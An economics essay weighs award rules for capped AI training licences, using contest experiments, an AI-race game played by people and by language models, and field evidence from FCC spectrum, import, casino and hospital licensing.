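Total spending can keep rising in the laboratory as contestants join, although theory predicts that it will level off. In a 2012 experiment described by Sheremeta, Lim and colleagues found that spending exceeded the prediction by 30 per cent with two contestants, 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine. For one licence worth $10 billion, these rates imply total spending of $6.5 billion, $12.1 billion and $29.3 billion, whereas the formula gives $5 billion, $7.5 billion and $8.9 billion. No sensible group of companies would spend $29 billion on a $10 billion licence. But if mistakes become even somewhat more common with more applicants, a regulator has more reason to limit their number than the theory suggests.

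Offering several prizes doesn't prevent overspending. *Varying the Intensity of Competition in a Multiple Prize Rent Seeking Experiment* (Anderson and Freeborn) tested five levels of competition. The most intense level followed the rules of Tullock's raffle. At lower levels, a participant's chance of winning depended more on their own spending than on other people's. Participants spent significantly more than predicted.

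Dividing a prize in proportion to spending helps more. In experiments covered by Sheremeta's review, bids were closer to the predicted amount when people shared the prize than when one randomly drawn winner took it all. People sharing the prize could see what each extra unit of spending bought them, and there was no winner to envy. The predicted amount is the same under both rules, though, so sharing removes only the spending above it. A regulator can't usefully split a training licence, but it could divide permits for computing power this way. More firms might then apply, since even a weak applicant would get something, and total spending could rise again.

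Too many people enter contests in some experiments but not in others. Anderson and Stafford (2003), in *An Experimental Analysis of Rent Seeking under Varying Competitive Conditions*, let people decide whether to compete and found far fewer entrants than theory predicted. An entry fee reduced the number of entrants and their spending on the contest. Giving participants unequal costs also discouraged entry, but it did not generally reduce spending, although theory predicted it would.

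*Contests with entry fees* reports the opposite result for entry. In five of its treatments, theory predicted that some people would enter and others would stay out, and in four of these more people entered than predicted. Higher fees reduced bids only slightly, and people overbid at every fee.

The size of the prize may explain part of the disagreement. In *Endogenous entry in contests*, Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012) gave participants a choice between a contest and a safe alternative. In theory, people enter until both pay the same. When the prize was small, entrants earned less than the alternative paid. When it was large, they earned more, so more people could have profited by entering. In *Information Disclosure in Contests with Endogenous Entry*, fewer people entered when the alternative paid better.

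If companies behave in the same way, a very valuable licence might attract fewer applicants than the 24 implied by the free-entry calculation, and the winners would keep some of the rent. This would also help explain the Tullock paradox, which is that spending outside the laboratory is surprisingly low. Spending in laboratory contests is so high partly because most of them enter every participant automatically and give them money to spend.

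### What happens to prices after a licence auction

Companies that pay for licences often warn that they will have to charge customers more. Most economists reply that the payment is a sunk cost and should not affect prices, because a firm that could earn more by raising its price would do so even if its licence had been free.

*Een prijs van veilen* (Offerman and Potters, 2002) describes an experiment that tested this. The 80 participants were split into groups of four, and the members of each group competed for two places in a market. The two who got in had identical costs and each chose a price, and whoever charged more lost customers. Everyone first practised for ten periods to learn roughly what a place was worth. In ten of the groups, the two highest bidders then bought the places, and in the other ten a lottery assigned them for free.

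During the practice periods, prices in both the auction and lottery groups moved towards 60, the level game theory predicts. After the places were assigned, prices rose in the auction groups and stayed above those in the lottery groups. The market was the same in both, so the difference came from how the places were assigned.

In *Does Auctioning of Entry Licences Induce Collusion* (2006), an auction raised average prices when several sellers shared the market but not when there was only one. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that sellers add the licence fee to their costs, because a monopolist could do that too. Offerman and Potters favoured that explanation in an earlier version (2000), but the published study suggests that the cause is risk-taking. A seller who has just paid a lot for a licence starts with a loss and wants to recover it quickly. One way is to set a high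 price and hope that the rival does the same, which earns a lot if the rival follows and little if it doesn't. Participants seemed more willing to try this just after an expensive auction, and competition returned as they recovered their losses.

On this account, the effect comes from having paid, so a fixed fee of the same size could have a similar effect. The theory that sunk costs don't affect later decisions seems to be wrong, at least for inexperienced people in a small market. It is less certain whether a large company would behave this way. Offerman and Potters found that a typical mobile phone package cost about €750 a year in the four European countries where licences had been most expensive and €550 in the four where they had been cheapest. But firms also bid more where they expect to charge more, so these figures can't show whether expensive licences raised prices.

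An auction of training licences could be worthwhile even if it led to collusion. If three licensees went as far as charging the monopoly price, buyers would lose $25 billion by the Cournot figures. The licensees would receive $10 billion of that as extra profit, and the other $15 billion would be lost altogether. In the earlier comparison of award rules, an auction wasted $23.5 billion less than a hearing, so society would still be $8.5 billion better off with the auction. Buyers would be worse off unless the government spent the auction revenue on them. A closed lottery would avoid both the waste and the higher prices. The experiment couldn't measure what an auction gains by selecting more efficient firms, because all its sellers had the same costs.

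Offerman and Potters studied prices rather than safety, but if a large payment makes managers more willing to take risks to recover it, they might also shorten safety tests. A regulator that auctioned licences would therefore have reason to inspect the winners most closely in their first years.

### A race between safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran an AI race as an online game. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each player was a technology company with one rival, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half.

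Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the two split the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

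The rules imply the following average earnings, in units, for a race of the expected length, nine rounds. The last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
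| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always chose Unsafe would lose nearly everything. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against a Safe rival would win the whole prize at a 10 per cent risk, so each player had a strong reason to get slightly ahead. This is much the same incentive as in the theoretical races where a small lead decides who wins.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how often they would choose Unsafe. In the 10 per cent treatment, which the researchers added later, people chose Unsafe significantly more often.

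They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This is a correlation, since earlier rounds influence both players, but it fits the idea that one company's shortcut makes other companies more likely to take one. If so, inspections that reassure each developer that its rivals are acting safely could prevent some shortcuts.

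The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of extra lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, the estimated effect was the opposite, with each step of extra lead raising the odds by about 19 per cent. On this evidence, it would be premature to design a licensing system around the dangers of laggards.

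The experiment also can't show whether a cap would make a race safer. Every race had two players, so the number of rivals never changed. A setback hurt only the winner, while in the models that favour fewer developers, a catastrophe hurts everyone. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more, so they had little to lose. An executive who feared prison or a real disaster might be much more careful.

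### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models, each of which played against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
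| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but no model reproduced the variety of human play. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while GPT-5-nano's games fell almost entirely into three. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

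A model can also make plausible moves without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules, it recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They did not report this test for the seven models in the table, so it is hard to know how far those models' choices were strategic.

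Telling a model that its executive liked risk rather than avoided it raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's own attitudes to risk made almost no difference to their choices. Someone using language models to predict how developers would respond to a cap could therefore get nearly any answer by changing the instructions.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which the human experiment did not include. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the number of players increased. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so these races could not isolate the effect of competition.

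## Field evidence from American radio and mobile telephone licences

American mobile telephone licences come closest to a field test of award rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) awarded them by comparative hearing, then by lottery and then by auction, all within about twelve years. The technology and the value of a licence also changed over that period, which makes the rules harder to compare, but applicants had far more at stake than the few dollars offered in a laboratory.

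Hazlett (1998) recounts in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* that, from 1927, the government held hearings to choose among rival applicants for broadcasting licences and charged the winners nothing. Congress allowed lotteries for most other radio licences in 1981 and auctions in 1993, which economists had been asking for since the 1950s.

### Hearings

In 1981 the FCC decided to allow two cellular telephone licences in each of 734 local markets. It reserved one for the local telephone company and the other for outside firms. It held hearings to choose between rival applicants in the 30 largest markets.

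Kwerel (2000), in *Spectrum Auctions Do Not Raise the Price of Wireless Services*, counts 141 applications for the outsiders' licences in those markets, or 4.7 per licence. Telephone companies submitted only 52 for theirs, or 1.7 per licence. Where several telephone companies served one area, they often settled among themselves and filed a single application, which made a hearing unnecessary. Laboratory contestants who can talk to each other do much the same. A handful of frontier developers might settle too, but a joint application for a training licence would combine firms that the public might prefer to keep separate.

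The outsiders' hearings took two years on average, even after the FCC had streamlined them, according to *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* (Kwerel and Williams, 1993). People disagreed about which criteria should count and how much weight to give each, and applicants ran up huge legal bills. The money mostly paid lawyers and engineers to prepare applications, litigate and lobby, according to *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001).

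Kwerel and Felker (1985), who worked at the FCC, estimated the cost of awarding a licence in a hypothetical cellular market. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, cited the estimate in a letter supporting auctions. According to the letter (FTC, 1986), an auction would cost about a sixth as much as a hearing or a lottery, saving about half a million dollars per market. This implies costs of about $600,000 for a hearing or a lottery and $100,000 for an auction. These figures were forecasts, since the FCC had never auctioned a licence. The equal cost of hearings and lotteries fits the theory of free entry, which predicts that cheaper lottery applications attract more applicants.

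When the government gave out broadcast licences for free, politicians could use their influence over licensing for personal and political gain. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, describe how Lyndon Johnson, then a congressman, befriended the FCC's chairman and staff and helped his wife acquire radio and television stations cheaply. In 1970 an aide to President Nixon visited the heads of the three television networks to complain about their coverage, and reported that they were "very much afraid of us". Networks came to accept hints of trouble with licence renewals as a normal part of business. Hazlett and colleagues think this influence explains why the congressional committees that supervised the FCC resisted auctions for so long. Officials who could refuse an AI company a training licence would be equally tempted to put pressure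 on it if its chatbot answered millions of political questions.

### The cellular lotteries

After the first 30 markets, the FCC still had 1,408 cellular licences to award, far too many for hearings, so it drew the winners by lot between 1984 and 1989. Applying was free until 1987, and by 1993 the fee was $230. Citizens could enter once per market and had to show that they had the money and technical skill to build and run a telephone system.

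Firms known as application mills soon sold standard applications, complete with engineering drawings and financial documents, at a modest price. Hazlett and colleagues explain that investors with no experience of telephones passed the test by obtaining proof of competence from established suppliers. In return, the investors promised the suppliers the contracts to build and run the system if the application won. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, about 280 per licence, and their weight broke the shelves at its processing centre in Gettysburg.

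Lotteries were quicker than hearings but still slow. Kwerel and Williams put the average time at over a year per licence, partly because there were so many applications and partly because officials had to check the provisional winners' qualifications after the draw. More than six years passed between the decision to use lotteries and the last draw.

Many lottery winners did not intend to run a telephone company, and the rules let them sell their licences with few restrictions. The licences therefore tended to end up with firms that could use them, but slowly and at some expense. Brokers earned an estimated $190 million from cellular licence deals in 1991. A company that wanted a regional or national network had to buy it piece by piece from hundreds of owners, any of whom could hold out for a better price, and American networks took longer than European ones to reach national coverage. The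 profit from resale went to the lottery winners, which is why so many people entered.

### How much of the licences' value applicants used up

In a 1993 paper, the economists Thomas Hazlett and Robert Michaels compared what applicants in these lotteries spent with what the licences were worth, and used the ratio to measure rent dissipation. They could do this because cellular applicants mostly bought a standard product, and later sales gave some idea of a licence's value. Few other contests allow this comparison, since lobbying budgets are usually secret.

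According to Hazlett, applicants probably wasted between $500 million and $1 billion. That is roughly $1,250 to $2,500 for each of the nearly 400,000 applications, so the FCC's fee was a small part of the cost. The waste per licence was between $355,000 and $710,000, the same order of magnitude as Kwerel and Felker's forecast.

The licences were worth considerably more than applicants wasted in pursuing them. Coggins (1992), in *Rent Dissipation and the Social Cost of Price Policy*, summarises the finding as dissipation "often far from complete". Hazlett adds that the Treasury lost several times as much as applicants wasted. The Treasury's loss is roughly what the licences would have sold for, so if "several" means between three and five, applicants wasted 20 to 33 per cent of the licences' value. This estimate is rough, but it is far below the 100 per cent that the theory of free entry predicts.

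At those ratios an application returned three to five times its cost on average. One reason more people didn't apply is that each citizen could enter only once in each market. An investor with a one-in-280 chance would also almost certainly lose the whole stake, which puts off anyone who dislikes risk. And the licences may have looked less valuable at the time than they turned out to be, because few people foresaw how fast mobile telephones would spread. If so, total spending on applications may have been closer to the value applicants expected the licences to have. Differences between applicants, another common explanation for low dissipation, can't have mattered here, because every valid application had the same chance.

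Some of what applicants paid the mills was profit, which is a transfer, so counting all their spending as waste overstates it. But that estimate also leaves out the cost of waiting. Kwerel and Williams cite a study by Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelly that put the cost of regulatory delay in starting cellular service at more than $86 billion, at least 86 times what applicants wasted on the lotteries. Most of that cost can't be blamed on the award rule, because the FCC had also taken years to set aside frequencies.

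### What changed after auctions began

Congress finally agreed to auctions mainly because the government needed revenue and the existing system had stopped working, according to an interview in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions Spectrum Series* (2024). In July 1994 the FCC sold ten national paging licences in five days for $617 million. In March 1995 it raised $7 billion by selling 99 licences for a new generation of mobile telephones.

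The table compares the three award rules. The average times are the FCC's own, and the costs follow from Kwerel and Felker's forecast.

| | Hearings | Lotteries | Auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years used for mobile licences | 1982–84 | 1984–89 | From 1994 |
| Applications per licence | 4.7 from outside firms, 1.7 from telephone companies | About 280 | Fewer bidders than licences |
| Average time to award | 720 days | 412 days | 233 days |
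| Forecast cost per market | $600,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Who got most of the licence's value | The winner | The winner | The Treasury |

The FCC reported over 1,800 qualified bidders for over 8,000 licences. This figure isn't quite comparable with the number of applications, because one bidder could compete for hundreds of licences. But the speculators had clearly gone, since there was no profit in paying full price for a licence and reselling it the next day for the same amount.

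Gregson's *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* notes that resales also became less common. In the 1995 auction, Sprint, a new entrant to mobile telephones, won 29 of the 51 regional licences it needed for a national network, and it had begun service by the end of that year. Under the lotteries, it would have had to track down the winners one at a time to buy their licences.

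Kwerel tested the common fear that firms which pay for licences charge customers more. The original owners of cellular licences got them free, and many later sold them, so Kwerel could compare prices before and after the first sale. Over three-year periods, average prices fell by 12 per cent in markets where a licence was sold and by 10 per cent in markets without a sale. Over one-year periods, they fell by 5 per cent with a sale and 8 per cent without. These results give little support to Offerman and Potters' finding that sellers in a laboratory charged more after an auction.

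It doesn't quite refute them either. The one-year figures slightly support them, and they found that the effect wore off with time. Kwerel also points out that buyers in New York and Los Angeles charged no more than rivals with free licences, but if an expensive purchase led both firms to raise their prices, comparing the two would not reveal the increase. The comparison with other markets is more convincing, but many of the sales took place in 1995, just as new competitors were arriving.

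In some early FCC auctions, firms used the last digits of their bids to send messages to rivals. A firm that bid $36,000,326 was telling rivals that it wanted licence number 326 and, by implication, that they should not bid for it. The FCC responded by making firms choose their bids from a list of set amounts, and from 2008 it hid bidders' identities.

The FCC made a more expensive mistake in 1996, when it reserved a block of licences for small firms and let them pay over ten years. It charged about 6.5 per cent interest, when investors would have wanted around 14. Winning bids were more than twice as high as the year before. As Hazlett and colleagues explain, a winner could make its first interest payment, wait to see whether the licence rose in value, and go bankrupt if it didn't. The largest winner, NextWave, bid $4.8 billion and eventually paid $1.6 billion after returning some of its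 licences. Much of the spectrum didn't reach working telephone companies until 2004 and 2005. Hazlett and colleagues put the loss at $65 billion or more, which exceeds the $52.6 billion raised by all the FCC's auctions up to 2008.

Letting winners pay in instalments weakened the auctions, as the theory predicted. A government that wanted to help start-ups bid for training licences would do better to give them money than to offer credit secured on the licence.

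### What consumers gained from more licences

The 1995 auction changed the award rule and also ended the limit of two mobile companies per market. Average revenue per minute of calls fell from over 50 cents before the auction to 6.4 cents in 2007, at least 70 per cent below the level implied by the earlier trend. Better technology must account for some of this fall, but Hazlett and colleagues attribute much of it to competition, which led companies to sell large bundles of minutes at a flat rate.

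GAO's *Concerns About Competition in the Cellular Telephone Service Industry* (1992) found no evidence that cellular companies had colluded to set the old prices. Two firms that each pursue their own interests can keep prices well above cost without colluding, as in the Cournot model, and a regulator can't fix that by policing cartels.

Hazlett and Muñoz (2009), in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*, used data from 28 countries between 1999 and 2003 to estimate how the price of a call varied with the amount of spectrum in use and market concentration, after allowing for income, population density and other differences. More spectrum and more competition both went with lower prices. A cap on the number of training licences would affect prices by limiting competition. A cap on total training computation would act more like a shortage of spectrum, because it would limit what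 each developer could supply even if there were dozens of them. The estimates assume that extra spectrum has a similar effect in every country, a strong assumption that the data were too thin to test.

Hazlett and Muñoz estimate that American consumers gain a surplus of at least $150 billion a year from mobile telephones. The FCC raised about $53 billion in total from fourteen years of auctions of all kinds of wireless licences, little more than a third of that annual surplus. A policy that makes licences scarcer to increase auction revenue therefore risks costing consumers much more than the government gains.

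Auction revenue has some value beyond the transfer itself, because it lets the government collect less in taxes that discourage work and investment. The usual rule of thumb is that each dollar raised saves 33 cents in tax distortions. In the running example, cutting the number of licensees from five to three would raise up to $7.8 billion more at auction. This would save up to about $2.6 billion in tax distortions, almost enough to offset the $2.8 billion lost because some people go without the service.

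But the mobile telephone figures suggest that the Cournot example understates how much consumers lose from scarcity. With two firms, the example implies that consumers gain exactly as much as the firms earn. Research cited by Hazlett and Muñoz on the cellular licences of the 1980s, when each market had two, found that consumers gained at least ten times what the firms earned. If AI is similar, buyers could lose far more from a cap than the $10.6 billion calculated earlier.

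### Europe's mobile licences

European governments awarded licences for third-generation (3G) mobile telephones at around the same time, some by auction and others by beauty contest. In 2000 Britain's auction raised about £22.5 billion and Germany's about €50 billion. Sweden held a beauty contest that year, charged almost nothing and turned down Telia, its largest operator. The winners promised to cover nearly the whole population by the end of 2003 but missed the deadline.

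Kwerel argues that an obligation a firm wouldn't have chosen for itself costs it money just as a bid does, so if cash payments raised prices, obligations would too. Sweden in effect charged for its licences by having firms commit to building radio masts. A regulator could likewise charge for AI training licences by having firms commit to safety work, but the Swedish case shows how easily applicants promise too much when promises decide who wins.

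Some governments sold fewer licences than they could have. In 2001 Belgium and Greece each offered four licences at a high minimum price and sold only three. They collected about €45 per inhabitant, which by the rule of thumb is worth about €15 in lower tax distortions. Hazlett and Muñoz estimate that leaving the fourth block of spectrum idle probably cost each country more than the revenue was worth. Italian regulators proposed withdrawing a licence to push up the bidding but didn't do it.

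Turkey auctioned two licences one after the other and set the minimum price for the second at the winning bid for the first. The first winner bid so much that nobody would match it, which kept a rival out of the market, as one would expect from the Cournot figures.

### What does not carry over to AI

Two stations that use the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so regulators have to refuse some applicants. The FCC made this shortage worse by allowing only two cellular companies and by restricting what licensees could do with their frequencies. A limit on the number of AI developers would be entirely a choice. A regulator with many good applicants could issue more licences the next day, without first having to find more spectrum as the FCC did. The benefit of a cap on AI licences would therefore have to outweigh both the contest for licences and the higher prices,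 whereas radio regulators could say that they had no alternative.

Frontier AI licences are also unlikely to attract 400,000 applications. Anyone could buy a cellular application from a mill, but only a few companies can train a frontier model. Still, thousands of paper telephone companies passed the FCC's qualification test, and a written safety plan would be at least as easy to produce in bulk, particularly now that language models can write one in minutes. A regulator would do better to ask for evidence that is hard to buy, such as an applicant's record of training and securing models.

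Kwerel and Williams argue that the award rule has little effect on who ends up with a radio licence, because the best users buy out the rest. A regulator could hardly let a training licence be sold to the highest bidder, and if it vetted every buyer, mistakes in the original award would last longer. Choosing well the first time therefore matters more in AI than it did in radio, which is some argument for a hearing or a safety score despite their poor record on cost.

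Auctions of training licences would also lose some of their speed. Kwerel and Williams expected auctions to be quick because the FCC would no longer need to examine bidders' technical and financial qualifications. An incompetent telephone company lost its investors' money and dropped its customers' calls, but an AI developer's model might help someone build a weapon. The auction would therefore have to begin with a slow and contestable review of each bidder's safeguards.

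The largest sums in the telephone evidence are the hardest to apply to AI. Consumers lost $86 billion by waiting for cellular service and got nothing in return, and a fourth or fifth telephone company endangered nobody. But in Gan's model of the AI race, delay and fewer rivals can both make a catastrophe less likely. Whether the telephone figures count against a cap on AI developers depends mostly on how much of that danger is real, which we can't learn from radio licences.

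## Field evidence from import, casino, hospital and bank licences

Evidence from four other kinds of licence fills some of the gaps in the telephone evidence. Import licences give an idea of how large the waste can be, and casino licences show how a few large firms compete. Studies of hospitals cover prices and quality after licences are awarded, and studies of banks cover whether a valuable licence makes its holder more careful.

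### Import licences in India and Turkey

In the 1960s, India and Turkey used licences to restrict imports. A firm with a licence could buy goods at the world price and sell them at home for much more. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, the 1974 article that named rent-seeking, Krueger estimated how much these licences were worth.

Krueger's estimate for India in 1964 started from the report of a government committee on corruption, which valued import licences at one to five times their face value. Krueger used a more cautious 75 per cent of the value of imports, which gives 10.3 billion rupees in rents from import licences, or 5.1 per cent of national income according to Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*. Rents from other controls, mainly on goods such as steel, cement and coal, brought the total to 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 per cent. Using the committee's lowest figure,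 import licences alone would have come to 6.8 per cent.

The Turkish estimate rests on better data. For a sample covering about a tenth of Turkey's imports in 1968, the goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and landing charges. Wholesalers sold them for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed wholesalers a normal markup of 50 per cent and attributed the remaining 1,404 million, about 2.6 times what the goods cost on arrival, to the licences. Imports were 6 per cent of national income, so the licences were worth about 15 per cent of national income. This estimate depends heavily on the markup, and would fall to about 7.5 per cent if wholesalers had needed 100 per cent to cover their costs. The estimate also depends on the other nine-tenths of imports being like the sample.

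Krueger used a simple model to work out how much is wasted from the value of the licences. In it, people leave farming to compete for licences until competing pays no better, on average, than farming. If the licences bring $1 million in rent and a farm worker produces $1,000 worth of food, a thousand people give up farming to compete for them. The country loses $1 million worth of food, equal to the rent.

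Krueger said that this holds only if people compete for the rents, and thought it difficult or impossible to measure how much they do. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012), a post on an economics blog, objects to later articles that treat the value of the licences as the amount of rent-seeking, when it is only an upper limit. Contestants in laboratory experiments sometimes spend more than the prize is worth, but importers who did so for long would go out of business. The post wrongly attributes India's 7.3 per cent to Turkey, but its objection applies to both countries.

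The American cellular lotteries suggest how far below that limit the waste might be. Applicants used up resources worth roughly 20 to 33 per cent of the licences' value. At the same rate, competition for import licences would have cost India 1.0 to 1.7 per cent of its national income and Turkey 3 to 5 per cent. Importers may well have used up a larger share than the lottery applicants, because they could keep spending to get more licences, while a citizen could enter a cellular lottery only once per market.

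Krueger's account of how firms competed is at least as useful for AI as the totals. When officials gave out licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm with idle machines could still gain by building another factory. Free computing permits that depend on past use have the same problem, and some of the waste would be visible as half-empty data centres. When officials divided licences among all applicants, too many importers stayed in business, each too small to be efficient. A regulator that divided computing power this way might end up with a dozen developers, none with enough to train a frontier model.

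When officials had discretion, firms moved to the capital, paid bribes or hired officials after they retired. A bribe is a transfer, but Krueger points out that the prospect of collecting bribes can cause waste. People take extra degrees or stay unemployed while they wait for a government job. Well-paid jobs at AI companies for former regulators could have a similar effect.

Krueger also noted that banning imports of a good can be better than setting a quota, because there are then no licences to compete for. In the running example, though, a ban on frontier training would save at most $30 billion in wasteful competition and cost buyers $45 billion. A government can also reduce the waste by restricting who may compete. Krueger observed that it then appears to favour one group, whereas letting everyone compete avoids that appearance at a higher economic cost.

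### Three casino licences in New York

In December 2025, after more than a decade of debate, New York State awarded three licences for full casinos in New York City. Eight companies competed for them, according to River Journal's *New York Awards Three Downstate Casino Licenses After Years of Debate*. Each had to accept a licence fee of at least $500 million and invest at least another $500 million. A state board picked Bally's, Hard Rock and Resorts World. *NYS Gaming Commission Approves Three Casino Licenses in the Bronx and Queens* (Jordan, 2025) reports that the State Gaming Commission approved all three by seven votes to none on 15 December.

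The fees bring the state at least $1.5 billion, and they probably also reduced waste. A fee that only winners pay makes winning less valuable, so applicants have less reason to spend money trying to win. By Clark and Riis's formula, eight identical applicants for three licences spend 72 per cent of the licences' combined value. Each dollar of fees therefore cuts their other spending by about 72 cents. If the casino companies behaved like firms in that model, the fees reduced wasteful spending by nearly $1.1 billion.

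The bidders also competed through what they promised to build. Steve Cohen, the owner of the New York Mets baseball team, and Hard Rock proposed an $8 billion project, according to Bloomberg Government's *Steve Cohen, Bally's, Genting Picked to Run Casinos in NYC* (2025). That is 16 times the minimum investment. At most part of the difference is waste, because visitors will use whatever the partners build, and the partners might have built much of it anyway. For example, if they would have spent $6 billion without any rivals, and the other $2 billion pays for features worth $1.5 billion to the public, competition has wasted $500 million.

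Only the winners have to keep such promises. The five unsuccessful companies lost what they had spent on preparing and promoting their bids, but they did not have to build a casino first. In a safety-scored award for AI, applicants could likewise compete by promising future safety spending, and only the licensees would have to pay for it. This would avoid much of the waste that arises when the losers also have to do the safety work in advance.

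It would work only if the regulator could enforce the promises, which Sweden failed to do with its mobile telephone companies. New York requires each casino project to name an independent monitor, approved by the commission, who will report every quarter for at least the next five years. Bally's licence lasts 15 years, according to Bronx Times' *Bally’s wins state casino license to build a casino-hotel complex* (2025), so a monitor who served only the minimum term would miss most of it. A five-year minimum may be reasonable for a casino, whose largest promises concern construction, but an AI developer would train several new models in that time and might have to meet new safety commitments for each.

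New York's commission could grant up to three casino licences, amNewYork reports, so it could have withheld one if the bids had been poor. An AI regulator would need the same freedom. Otherwise, if four developers applied for three licences, it might have to license one it did not trust.

The fees and investments do not measure rent-seeking, because they leave out what the eight companies spent on lobbying and publicity. The case is therefore better evidence on how to design an award among a few large firms than on how much such firms waste. It also shows how an established firm can compete with newcomers, since Resorts World already ran a smaller gambling hall at a Queens racetrack and won permission to expand it.

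### Permission to open or expand a hospital

Most American states require a hospital to obtain a certificate of need before it opens, expands or buys certain equipment. New York passed the first such law in 1964. Congress pushed other states to follow in 1975, hoping to hold down costs, but dropped the policy in 1986. In January 2024, 35 states still had these laws. Regulators decide whether the community needs the service (Cato Institute, *Certificate of Need*), so they can refuse a competent applicant. In that respect the laws are closer to capped than to uncapped licensing, even though they set no fixed limit.

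Existing hospitals can often object to a rival's application. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2025), in *How Do Certificate-of-Need Laws Affect Hospitals?*, found that only six of the 38 states with some form of certificate-of-need law forbid such objections. Among applications that went through a formal review in Kentucky between 2019 and 2023, regulators refused 57 per cent of those that were opposed and 16 per cent of those that were not. Opposed applications took 10.2 months on average, and unopposed ones took 5.4. Rivals may have chosen to fight the weakest applications, so these figures don't prove that opposition caused the refusals. Still, a training regulator that let current licensees object to new applicants would give them an easy way to delay a competitor.

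Certificate-of-need laws limit competition. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed sixteen studies of competing facilities and programmes and concluded that all of them pointed to less competition. One of the better studies, by Stratmann and colleagues, followed states from 1991 to 2019, during which six stopped requiring certificates for outpatient surgery centres. The number of centres per person rose by more than 40 per cent, and by more than 90 per cent in rural areas. The researchers found no sign that the new centres forced rural hospitals to close, which supporters of the laws had feared.

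The evidence on prices is mixed. Three studies, one each on hip replacements, shoulder replacements and simple knee operations, found lower prices in states with certificate laws, while a fourth found that knee and shoulder replacements cost more there. One likely reason is that government programmes set many American medical prices, so a hospital with few rivals often can't charge more. AI developers set their own prices, so the hospital studies are a poor guide to how a cap would affect AI prices.

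Total spending is more informative. Bailey and Hamami compared four states that repealed their laws between 1996 and 2016 with states that kept them, and found that the laws raised health spending by about 3 per cent per person, and by as much as 12 per cent for people in poorer health. Ho and Ku-Goto found that heart bypass operations became cheaper after repeal, and that the savings more than covered the fixed costs of the new facilities. They did not find this for a less invasive procedure that opens blocked arteries.

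Supporters hoped the laws would also improve care, because a hospital with fewer rivals performs more operations and surgeons may get better with practice. All eighteen studies of operations per hospital found that the laws increased the number, but patients don't seem to have benefited much. An early study found more deaths after bypass surgery in states without the laws. Ho and colleagues later compared states that dropped their bypass rules with states that kept them. Deaths were lower at first in the states that dropped the rules, but the difference did not last.

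Two of the stronger studies reached different results on heart disease. Chiu compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders from 1968 to 1982 and found that heart attack deaths rose by 6 to 10 per cent three years after a state introduced a certificate-of-need law. *The Relationship Between Certificate of Need Laws and Mortality* (Cantor, Horwitz and colleagues, 2025) examined repeals between 1979 and 2004 and found that cancer deaths, mainly from lung cancer, fell briefly afterwards, but deaths from cardiovascular disease and from all causes did not change. Both results could be right, because repealing a law may not quickly undo its effects.

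A few good results favour the laws. In a study of areas near state borders, Horwitz and colleagues found that patients in states with the laws had fewer scans of little medical value but about as many useful ones. Another study found that rural patients under the laws travelled less far for radiation treatment in the South, but further in the Northeast and Midwest.

These studies give little reason to think that limiting the number of providers improves quality. But the hospital regulators mostly judged need and cost. A regulator of AI training that picked the safest applicants might do better, though the improvement would have to come from its judgement of safety rather than from reduced competition.

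Certificates also don't seem to have made hospitals more profitable. Conover and Sloan found that hospital profits rose four or more years after states lifted the laws. Courtemanche and Garuccio calculated that average operating margins in 2024 were 5.1 per cent in states with the laws and 5.9 per cent in states without them. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded their review, and a simple comparison of margins can't show what caused the gap. A plausible explanation is that the laws kept out rivals but also stopped existing hospitals from expanding.

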